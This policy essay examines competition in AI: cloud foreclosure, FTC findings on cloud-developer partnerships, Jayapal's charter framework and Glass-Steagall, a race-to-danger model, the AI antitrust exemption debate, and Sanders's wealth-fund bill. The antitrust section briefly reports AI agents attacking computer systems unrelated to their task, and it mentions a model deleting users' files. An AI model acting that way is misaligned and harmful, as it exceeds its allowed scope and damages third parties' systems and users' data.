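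Suppose a regulator or a long contract caps the price of compute at 20. Competing model makers then sell AI service at 20, users buy 80 units and the cloud company earns 1,600. If the cloud company has its own model and can shut the others out, it can charge users 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500. This foreclosure brings it an extra 900. The company can keep to the price cap and still foreclose competitors by making them wait longer for chips, much as a grid owner can delay connections. A neutrality rule that controls prices could therefore make foreclosure more attractive if regulators fail to detect such delays.

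Foreclosure can also protect future profits. Suppose an independent developer has the best model and, if it grows this year, will build its own cloud next year. Competition would then drive the profit on compute to zero. The existing cloud company could earn 2,500 by serving the developer this year, and nothing afterwards. Or it could cut the developer off and offer its own inferior model, which costs 20 more per unit to run. It would then charge 60, sell 40 units and earn 1,600 in each of the two years, for a total of 3,200, which is 700 more than it would earn by serving the developer. In 2002, the economists Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman described a similar motive for tying products together in fast-changing industries. Anthropic appears among the ten largest cloud companies, which suggests that a customer can become a competitor.

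Both examples assume there is only one cloud. In practice, a developer that Amazon cuts off can go to Google, Oracle or CoreWeave, and Amazon loses the revenue. The threat of being cut off is serious only when the other clouds are full or moving to them takes a long time.

### What the FTC found in the partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships, including internal documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best public evidence of how cloud companies behave towards model developers they have a stake in. It is a staff study that takes no position on whether anyone broke the law, and the published version omits many details.

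| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money was due to return to the investors. Anthropic's reported commitment to Google was larger than Google's investment. This arrangement makes it hard to tell how much of the cloud companies' growth reflects independent demand. One cloud company noted internally that it was taking little risk, because it could use the equipment itself or rent it to others if its partner failed.

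The cloud companies also gained some influence. One partnership required the developer to release its models on the partner's cloud as soon as it released them itself, and barred it from keeping substantially better versions for its own customers. Several partnerships limited what the developer could share with other clouds.

The information that cloud companies get from their partners is more troubling. One cloud company received weekly revenue trends from its partner. One document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for seeing developers' future needs for AI infrastructure. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models, and at least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were good enough. A cloud company that learns a competitor's sales, methods and plans as its supplier and investor can copy what works. But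 the developers agreed to these terms, and got compute and engineering help in return.

There is little evidence of actual foreclosure. Both Vanderbilt proposals cite one incident from the study, in which a cloud company with scarce chips gave a start-up lower priority to serve its large AI partner. Critics fear this conduct, but a supplier might also put its largest customer first without owning a stake in it. The staff also found that partners received much bigger discounts than some of those cloud companies advertise, but could not say whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good terms.

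Two of the five commissioners objected to the part of the study that discussed possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication but called that part speculation and told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and he is right about the limits of the evidence. Ferguson, whom President Trump made the FTC's chair three days later, also wanted the agency to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt competition from them.

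### How the partnerships have changed

The partnerships became less exclusive within a year of the study. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider but kept a right to match competing offers for new capacity. It gave up that right in October, when OpenAI reorganised. Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits, which had reportedly been capped at $92 billion, became a stake of about 27 percent. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Days later OpenAI signed a seven-year contract with Amazon worth $38 billion.

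Anthropic also added suppliers. In October 2025 it arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. The next month Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft also began offering Claude to its cloud customers that month. When Ramzanali and Rajan complained in January 2026 that Claude was not directly available on Azure, their complaint was already out of date.

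Both developers are now harder to cut off from computing power than when the FTC collected its documents, because each can shift work between several clouds. But ownership ties between cloud companies and developers have multiplied, and Microsoft now has stakes in two competing developers. Small start-ups have gained little, and they still have to wait for chips behind customers that have promised to spend tens of billions of dollars.

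### What separation might lose

A model runs faster and more cheaply on chips designed for it. Anthropic's engineers work closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future versions of Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic learns how to use the hardware efficiently, and Amazon learns what hardware a leading model requires. One participant in the partnerships told the FTC that joint design had given its cloud partner more performance for the money.

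If separation ended such work and added 10 to the cost of each unit in the example above, the monopoly price would rise from 50 to 55, sales would fall to 45, and users' benefit would fall by about a fifth. Policymakers would have to weigh this substantial loss against an uncertain gain from preventing foreclosure.

The Amazon case also shows that joint design does not require a single owner. Anthropic is a separate company that also uses chips from Google and Nvidia. The kind of separation that Narechania and Sitaraman suggest would leave Google's chip designers with its cloud, and the Gemini team could work with them as a customer. The main obstacle is that Ramzanali's bill counts access to competitively sensitive information as a beneficial interest, and engineers who design chips for a future model have to know a good deal about that model. Read literally, the bill could forbid Amazon's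 partnership with Anthropic, which is the best example of joint design by separate companies. Congress could fix this by allowing technical exchanges that the companies keep from their sales and strategy staff.

Separation could also reduce funding for AI developers. Cloud profits pay for Google's models and have paid for much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth. Ramzanali warns that dominant companies could use profits from one market to take over the next. But a ban would remove some of the few investors able to spend billions on an unproven developer. Developers could still raise money from funds and public shareholders, though this would probably be harder for new developers than for established ones.

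### The case for narrower remedies

In *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, the sequel to their paper for CERRE, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) repeat their objection to a general ban on vertical integration, adding that integration can help risky and expensive products reach a useful scale. They would allow partnerships between cloud companies and developers, with particular scrutiny of exclusivity clauses, and otherwise focus on whether customers can leave. Amazon and Microsoft were again among the CERRE members that gave the project support or advice.

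This approach follows from the economics of foreclosure. If a developer can move its work to another cloud in a week, its supplier has little power to hurt it, even if that supplier has its own models. But moving often takes much longer. Meyers and Bourreau cite the FTC's finding that OpenAI needed at least 17 months to migrate to Azure, which it finished doing in December 2020. Engineers have to learn new tools and may have to rewrite software for different chips. A developer that has adapted a model with a cloud company's own tools may be unable to move the adapted model to another cloud.

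Exit fees are easier to deal with, and Meyers and Bourreau support the EU Data Act's coming ban on switching charges. They cite the French competition authority's objection that customers cannot predict these fees when they choose a cloud, because the fees depend on how much data they will move years later. The fees may be trivial for a leading AI developer. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a large training run. The fees matter more to a company that moves data between two clouds every day.

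Technical barriers are therefore the larger problem, and the Data Act addresses these too. Providers of basic storage and computing must help a departing customer get equivalent results on the new cloud, and providers of more complex services must offer open interfaces. Meyers and Bourreau want regulators to apply such rules carefully. Common standards make switching easier, but they can discourage a cloud company from introducing a feature that its competitors cannot match. Telephone companies had mostly standardised their services before regulators made switching easy, whereas cloud services for AI are still changing quickly. Meyers and Bourreau suggest starting with clear information about how customers can move their work, and they note that AI developers are experienced buyers who can plan for the cost of leaving.

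The sharpest disagreement with Ramzanali is over cloud credits, the free computing that providers give to start-ups. He would ban them. Meyers and Bourreau would only monitor credits and discounts, since these are often a sign of competition. Suppose a start-up accepts $200,000 of credits, builds its product with the provider's tools and would later have to spend $300,000 to rebuild it elsewhere. The provider can then overcharge it by almost $300,000 before switching would save the start-up money. Several providers competing for the start-up might expect that profit and offer larger credits, which could offset the overcharge. A small cloud company that cannot afford to give away computing for years would still lose the customer. A ban on credits would help that company, but start-ups would immediately lose the free computing. Banning exclusivity conditions instead would let start-ups keep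 the credits and try a second cloud before they became dependent on the first.

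## The National AI Charter framework and its model in banking law

In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published her own plan for separating AI infrastructure from AI systems. Her National AI Charter Act is so far only a framework for a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, much as a national bank does, and the government could shut down companies that broke the charter's terms. Those terms would require separation and also cover safety testing, privacy, copyright and workers' rights, because Jayapal thinks the same market structures and profit motives cause problems in all these areas.

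### The terms of a charter

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the framework would require Congress to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also monitor compliance and manage federal testing. All charters would need new approval every ten years.

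A chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would also ban interlocking boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals. If read broadly, these bans would end most of the partnerships that the FTC studied, including Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

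Each company's board would have to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. On a board of ten, these three could see documents and raise objections but not outvote the rest. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

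Jayapal also wants a levy on what large technology companies have earned from personal data. Her press release, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), promises "direct payouts to all Americans" from the proceeds. Every $34 billion raised would provide about $100 a person. Citizens would get cash but no shares, unlike under proposals for a public stock fund. Her Capitol Forum article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), calls the levy a Monopoly Data Tax and describes it as returning money that companies made by tracking people. But the framework would also ban commercial surveillance by AI companies, so a tax on current profits from tracking would raise less as companies stopped. The government could collect a tax on past profits only once.

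### Approval by Congress

The $1 billion threshold is less than a fiftieth of the EU's market-value threshold for gatekeepers. The research company CB Insights counted 498 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion worldwide in mid-2025. If 500 companies needed approval, renewals alone would require about 50 decisions a year. Congress passed fewer than 300 laws in 2023 and 2024 combined.

Private companies could also manage their valuations to stay below the threshold. A start-up that sells 10 percent of its shares for $100 million is worth $1 billion. If it sells 10.5 percent for the same money, it is worth $952 million and can apply to the Authority instead.

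Banking law offers little support for this part of the plan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, grants national bank charters without a vote in Congress. The closer precedents are the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 for 20 years each. The First Bank's renewal failed by a single vote, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's renewal. During the fight over that renewal, the Second Bank lent money to congressmen and newspaper editors. Senator Daniel Webster, one of its chief defenders, complained to the bank's president in 1833 that his retainer had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual". State legislatures had similar trouble. New York approved banks one at a time until 1838, when disgust at bribery and favouritism led it to admit anyone who met fixed conditions.

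Jayapal wants to reduce the power of large technology companies, but having Congress vote periodically on whether each may exist would give them a strong reason to buy influence there. An agency applying published criteria would be safer and closer to how banks get their charters.

### What Amazon would have to sell

At an event on 1 December 2026, an interviewer asked Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. She said it would, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

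How much Amazon would have to sell is still unclear because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures.

| Part of Amazon | Probable category | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and Trainium chips | Infrastructure | Does a company that owns only infrastructure need a charter? |
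| Nova models | AI system | Do models that Amazon uses only for its own work count? |
| Bedrock, which offers Amazon's and other developers' models | Could be either | Is selling access to another company's model infrastructure? |
| Shares in Anthropic | Cross-shareholding | Does the ban cover small or non-voting stakes? |
| Online shop and pharmacy | Barred to a chartered AI company | Does software that recommends products make a shop an AI company? |

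If only companies that develop AI systems need charters, Amazon could sell Nova, its fairly small model business, along with its Anthropic shares, and keep its retail and cloud businesses. But if infrastructure companies need charters too, a retailer could not own the cloud business, which earns most of Amazon's profits, so Amazon would have to split into at least three parts.

Ramzanali's bill exempts private clouds, the data centres that companies build for their own use. Without this exemption, Meta could not train models on its own computers, and OpenAI could not build data centres to become less dependent on Microsoft. The separation rule would then push model developers back towards the hyperscalers.

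### The Glass-Steagall Act

Jayapal modeled the separation on a set of rules in the Banking Act of 1933, usually called the Glass-Steagall Act. Commercial banks take deposits and make loans. Investment banks underwrite securities, meaning they buy new bonds or shares from a company and resell them to investors. In the 1920s many large American banks did both, often through an affiliated company.

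Critics saw a conflict of interest. A bank that had made a bad loan to a railroad could have its affiliate sell the railroad's bonds to the public, and the railroad could use the money to repay the bank. Peru defaulted on its bonds in 1931, and Senate hearings in 1933 revealed that the affiliate of National City Bank, now Citibank, had sold Peruvian bonds despite internal warnings about the country's credit.

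The Act barred commercial banks from underwriting most corporate securities and barred securities firms from taking deposits. It also restricted common ownership and shared directors. Banks had a year to choose between the two businesses. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley in 1935.

The separation lasted for decades, but regulators gradually weakened it. The Act barred a bank from having an affiliate "engaged principally" in underwriting but did not define "principally". In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that an affiliate could earn up to 5 percent of its revenue from otherwise forbidden securities. It raised the limit to 10 percent in 1989 and 25 percent in 1996. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurer that owned a large investment bank, although the law did not yet clearly allow them to stay combined. Congress repealed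 the restrictions on affiliation and shared directors the following year. Vague terms in an AI charter could let a later regulator weaken the separation in the same way, without a vote.

### Whether Glass-Steagall was justified

In 1994 the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan tested whether banks' affiliates had misled investors. They paired bonds that affiliates had underwritten in the 1920s with similar bonds from independent investment banks, then compared how many had defaulted by 1940. The affiliates' bonds defaulted less often, though they should have done worse if affiliates had been unloading their parents' bad loans. The difference was largest among the riskier bonds, whose quality investors found hardest to judge.

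Kroszner and Rajan's explanation was that investors already knew about the conflict of interest and were wary of obscure bonds from a bank's affiliate, so the affiliates concentrated on better ones. Their finding does not rule out abuses like the Peruvian bonds, but it undermines the claim that they were typical. In 1997 the two economists found that investors paid less for bonds from a bank's internal department than for those from a separately incorporated affiliate. Banks had increasingly adopted the separate structure before the law required anything.

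The evidence that combining the businesses made banks fail is also weak. The economic historian Eugene White found that about 26 percent of national banks failed between 1930 and 1933, compared with about 7 percent of those with substantial securities businesses. The latter tended to be large banks, which had other advantages, so the comparison does not prove that underwriting made them safer.

Separating commercial from investment banking may even have reduced competition. Amar Gande, Manju Puri and Anthony Saunders found that underwriting fees fell when commercial banks returned to underwriting in the 1990s, especially for smaller and lower-rated bond issues. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could likewise be among the strongest challengers to established model developers, and separating compute from models would remove them as competitors.

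The financial crisis of 2008 revived support for the Act, although it would have allowed Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which were independent investment banks. The economist Luigi Zingales had supported its repeal but changed his mind in 2012 because of the effect on lobbying. He argued that commercial banks, investment banks and insurers used to lobby against each other, but wanted the same things after repeal. This argument applies fairly well to AI, since a cloud company without models would often want different laws from a model developer.

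The bond studies apply less directly because they measured whether customers received bad products, whereas critics of the hyperscalers mainly fear that rivals will be unable to get compute. Investors could protect themselves by paying less for a suspect bond, but a start-up waiting for chips has no equivalent defence unless another cloud provider has spare capacity.

### Whether more rivals make AI less safe

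The framework is meant to make the AI industry both less concentrated and safer. These goals can conflict. A company that stops to test its model may lose customers to one that does not, and more competitors could increase the pressure to skip testing.

Suppose *n* identical companies are racing to build a powerful system, and each chooses a level of haste, *h*, between 0 and 1. A company's chance of finishing first is its own haste divided by everyone's. Its haste is also the chance that its system causes a disaster if it wins. It profits only if it wins and avoids disaster, so if its rivals' haste adds up to *H*, it maximises:

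*h* / (*h* + *H*) × (1 − *h*)

If every company reasons this way, they all settle on:

*h* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1)

| Companies in the race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 47% |

Most of the danger in this example comes from having any rival at all. Doubling the number of companies from five to ten adds only three percentage points to the danger, so breaking up today's leaders would matter much less than whether they could be made to slow down together. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more detailed race in 2013 and found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

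These models leave out customers and employees who prefer careful companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on these customers and employees for what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he writes. This is plausible for safeguards that outsiders can see. Buyers can also punish the developer of a model that deletes their files, but they cannot easily judge which developer is more likely to cause a rare catastrophe.

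The economist Michael Keeley found in 1990 that greater competition had made American bank charters less valuable and that banks with less valuable charters, which had less to lose if they failed, took more risks. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló later showed that less competition could instead increase risk, because a bank with market power charges higher interest, which can push its borrowers into riskier projects. Keeley's finding is awkward for Jayapal's framework because the threat of losing a charter is strongest when few companies have one and each is very profitable, a situation the framework is supposed to end.

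A small number of companies is easier to inspect. Five teams of government engineers could follow five developers closely, but fifty developers would stretch the available expertise. But a government might not dare to shut down a company whose models run hospitals, banks and government agencies. The threat of a shutdown would be more believable if several rivals could take over those customers within weeks.

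Charters can also keep newcomers out, since a small company has to pay for the same tests and safety officer as a large one. The number of new American banks fell from about 100 a year before the financial crisis to about one a year afterwards. Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least three-quarters of this decline would have happened without new regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made banking less profitable. The remaining quarter or less could still matter in an industry where policymakers want more entrants.

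### The request for an antitrust exemption

Companies could also escape the race by agreeing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He proposed this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

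Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. With current models, he argued, they could use an extra year or two well. A coordinated slowdown would give developers that time without any of them losing its commercial position or the United States losing its lead.

Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the effects of many joint projects under a test called the rule of reason, but they usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without weighing its effects. A promise by rivals not to release better models before a certain date looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

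A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, accusing them of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled that year.

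Subscribers made a similar accusation against AI companies. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they filed an antitrust suit within about a week of Amodei's essay, alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow development and potentially harmed their paying customers.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more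 safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Critics had good reasons to suspect self-interest. An agreed pause would let the leading companies keep selling their existing models while spending less on new ones. If the government also bound newcomers to the agreement, nobody could use the pause to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei had not been concerned enough to delay the share sale.

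But a plan can serve the companies and still reduce risk. In the five-company race above, each company has a one-in-five chance of winning and a 56 percent chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so its expected gain is about 11 percent of the prize. If all five agreed to eliminate haste, the gain would rise to 20 percent and the danger would disappear. Lawmakers can therefore infer little from the companies' profit motive about whether a slowdown would make anyone safer. But that motive is a reason not to let the companies write the terms, since they could easily use the same meetings to agree on prices or customers.

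### Alternatives to an exemption

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically varied group of antitrust experts about the dispute. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned project. Two experts thought such letters could help, and one of them warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third preferred guidance to an exemption, partly because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. Another suggested working through a standard-setting organisation.

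In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute implies. For example, sharing a method for detecting a dangerous flaw is much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse" and proposes structured safety talks instead.

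Congress has already created a form of supervised cooperation for emergencies. Under the Defense Production Act, competitors that join a government-sponsored agreement can use it as a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials oversee the meetings. The government used this process in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI version would let companies discuss a slowdown, but officials would control the agenda and could end the arrangement.

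A law that set the pace of AI development for every company would make a private agreement unnecessary. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this kind of advance regulation. Amodei's November essay also proposes legislation, with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside each company, and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it needed no exemption because it acted alone.

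The proposal for embedded evaluators is also modeled on banking, where some supervisors work alongside the staff they oversee. Karpf objects that those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power. Jayapal's framework would provide it through a charter that the company could lose and federal inspectors who could order a shutdown. Congress could adopt those provisions without deciding whether Amazon must give up its cloud business.

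## The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to own a 50% stake in AI companies, whereas Jayapal's framework would control them through a charter they could lose. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make companies with large AI businesses give new shares to a public wealth fund, which would vote the shares and pay part of their value to citizens each year. Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* called the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

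### Which companies would pay

The levy applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* defines four kinds of AI business but names no companies, so those listed below are only likely examples.

| Business | Definition in the bill | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Used for AI models "at scale", or above 20 megawatts with very power-hungry or liquid-cooled racks | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave |
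| Computing infrastructure | Chips, and products containing them, for AI data centres or large-scale AI | Nvidia, AMD, Dell |
| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Advanced robotics | Machines that use AI to work at least partly on their own in commerce or industry | Makers of warehouse robots and driverless tractors |

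A data centre under 20 megawatts, about 1 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, still counts if it runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define.

The training threshold of 10²⁵ operations is also low by current standards. An Nvidia H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in about a month, and all the compute that OpenAI used in late 2025 would reach it in about four hours. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose systemic risks. The Sanders bill would have the Treasury adjust the training threshold every year to allow for better training methods, but it includes no such adjustment for the $200 million threshold.

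Meta is hard to classify because nearly all its revenue comes from advertising. It might owe little or nothing if only direct sales of AI count, but it would be one of the largest payers if advertising that AI selects also counts.

The bill's $200 million threshold is roughly a fortieth of the turnover threshold in the EU's Digital Markets Act, and crossing it costs far more. Yet the bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the targets as "the largest AI companies". If a start-up worth $4 billion crossed the threshold, its owners would lose $2 billion. The company would have to double in value before they were better off than if it had stayed small. It could not escape by splitting into sister companies, because the bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control.

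### How the fund would get its shares

A company with 100 shares could not satisfy the bill by handing over 50 of them. It would have to issue 100 new ones, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, so that the fund held 100 out of 200. To give the fund a fraction *s* of a company with *N* shares, the company must issue:

*N* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

An investor with 10 of the original shares would keep them, but they would represent 5 percent of the company instead of 10. The company would pay no cash.

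The company must do this for every class of share, which would weaken founders who control a company through shares that carry extra votes. Suppose outside investors hold 80 ordinary shares with one vote each, and the founders hold 20 shares with ten votes each. The founders have 200 of the 280 votes, or 71 percent. After the levy, the fund would also have 280 votes, and the founders' 200 would be 36 percent of the total.

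Sanders calls the levy a one-time tax, but the company would also have to match later share issues. For each new share it sold to investors or gave to employees, it would owe the fund another. This makes raising money by selling shares expensive. For example, suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the levy and the fund owns half. It sells investors $20 billion of new shares and builds a data centre worth $20 billion. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the fund's half is worth $110 billion. The new investors hold $20 billion, so the earlier private owners are left with $90 billion, $10 billion less than before.

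If each dollar raised adds *k* dollars of value, the earlier owners gain *k*/2 − 1 dollars, so they come out ahead only when *k* is more than 2, compared with more than 1 without the levy. Borrowed money and retained profits carry no such penalty, because the fund shares the cost. The matching rule would therefore most affect young developers, which have little profit to reinvest and rely on selling shares.

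Companies could not shrink the levy by buying back shares first. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the fund's stake to at least 60 percent. Business customers that buy more than about $30 million of AI products a year would have to tell the tax authorities who their suppliers are. A company that moved abroad would still owe the levy if it kept its American managers and a significant part of its business in the United States.

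### Dividing AI from other businesses

Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them under FTC supervision. The fund would then take half of the AI company only. An AI company could not run, finance or own shares in other kinds of business. It also could not share directors or officers with a company outside AI, or form a joint venture with one.

Google would have to give up Gemini, its TPUs and its AI data centres, but a single new company could own all three. That company could still favour Gemini when chips were scarce, which is the foreclosure that Narechania, Sitaraman and Ramzanali want to prevent. The clause would also allow Nvidia to own a cloud company and a model developer, though merger law might prevent this. Competition would gain mainly at the application layer, because Gemini's owner could no longer own Android or Gmail.

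It is also unclear where a company's AI business ends. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* compares separating it from the rest of the company to separating online and offline businesses in 1998, shortly before that distinction blurred. Google's search engine uses Gemini to write answers, and many of Amazon's data centres run both AI and ordinary websites.

The clause has another problem. It bars any entity "engaged in any business other than" AI from holding an AI company, but the bill does not define "held". If the word means controlled, the clause simply stops a retailer from owning an AI company. If it means owning any shares, Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI, and fund managers might have to sell their AI shares too.

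A separation also gives shareholders a reason to lower the value of the AI company's shares. For example, an AI business worth $1 trillion would owe the fund shares worth $500 billion. If its parent first loaded it with $400 billion of debt and kept the borrowed cash, all its shares would be worth $600 billion and the fund's half would be worth $300 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warned in *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law review article behind the bill, that companies could "play games with the value" of shares in a separate AI entity. The bill has no rules for dividing debts, patents or cash, although the Treasury could write some. Ninety days is very little time to check the results. By comparison, AT&T had about two years to carry out its break-up.

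### The commission

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, within the Treasury, would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House. The commission would have a chair, a vice-chair, and one member each for labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to the same party. However, the minority party's leaders would write none of the lists, so a party that controlled both chambers could choose which of its opponents were eligible.

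Commissioners could not own shares in an AI company or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they could not join one for five years after leaving the commission. They would serve five-year terms, which the bill doesn't stagger, so all seven terms could expire at about the same time.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, although they will often conflict. Replacing 10,000 employees with its own software might make a company more solvent but harm its workers, and a commissioner could defend voting for or against the change.

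The commission would also choose people to represent the fund on each company's board. Directors normally owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but these directors could pursue the commission's goals even at the shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it. The same immunity would cover the whole board when it acted with them.

The commission would publish its votes every three months. A yearly report would describe the main positions its representatives took on boards, leaving out confidential company information. The clause on this report is carelessly drafted, since it refers to commissioners who sit on AI companies' boards, while another clause forbids commissioners from doing so.

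The bill also bans the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates competing companies or has that effect. American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals. The ban could also defeat one of the bill's purposes. If the commission made five developers wait for the same safety test before releasing new models, it would slow the race between them, but it would probably also be coordinating their competitive conduct. (Whether one owner of several rivals weakens competition without any such instruction is a separate dispute, which also concerns pension funds.)

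### What half the votes could block or compel

If every shareholder voted, the fund's half of the votes would be one short of a majority, so it could block many proposals but not pass any on its own. It would often have more power than that because some private shareholders never vote. For example, if the fund has 100 votes and private owners cast only 90 of their 100, the fund wins. The table follows the usual rules in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

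| Decision | Usual requirement | What the fund could do |
|---|---|---|
| Merger or change to the company's charter | A majority of all votes | Block it, but not pass it alone |
| Election of directors | More votes than the other candidates | Win every contested seat if enough private owners stay away |
| Shareholder resolution | A majority of votes present | Usually pass it, though most resolutions are only advisory |
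| Releasing a model or cutting jobs | A decision by managers, under the board | Nothing directly, so board seats matter most |

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill goes further, because it requires the commission to elect as many representatives as its shares "entitle" it to. Shareholders usually vote on each seat separately, so the largest bloc can win every seat. A court might read "entitle" to mean half the seats, but the text does not specify that.

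With five of the ten seats, the fund's directors could block anything that needs the board's approval, such as a large acquisition or a new share issue. They would need a sixth vote to dismiss the chief executive or order a pause in training. During a deadlock, managers could continue work the board had already approved, including releasing models. If the deadlock threatened serious harm to the company, a Delaware court could appoint someone to break it.

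The fund could also gain a majority by accident. If the fund and private owners each held 100 shares, and the company bought back 10 of the private owners' shares and none of the fund's, the fund would hold 100 of the remaining 190, or 53 percent. Private owners would therefore have good reason to oppose buybacks.

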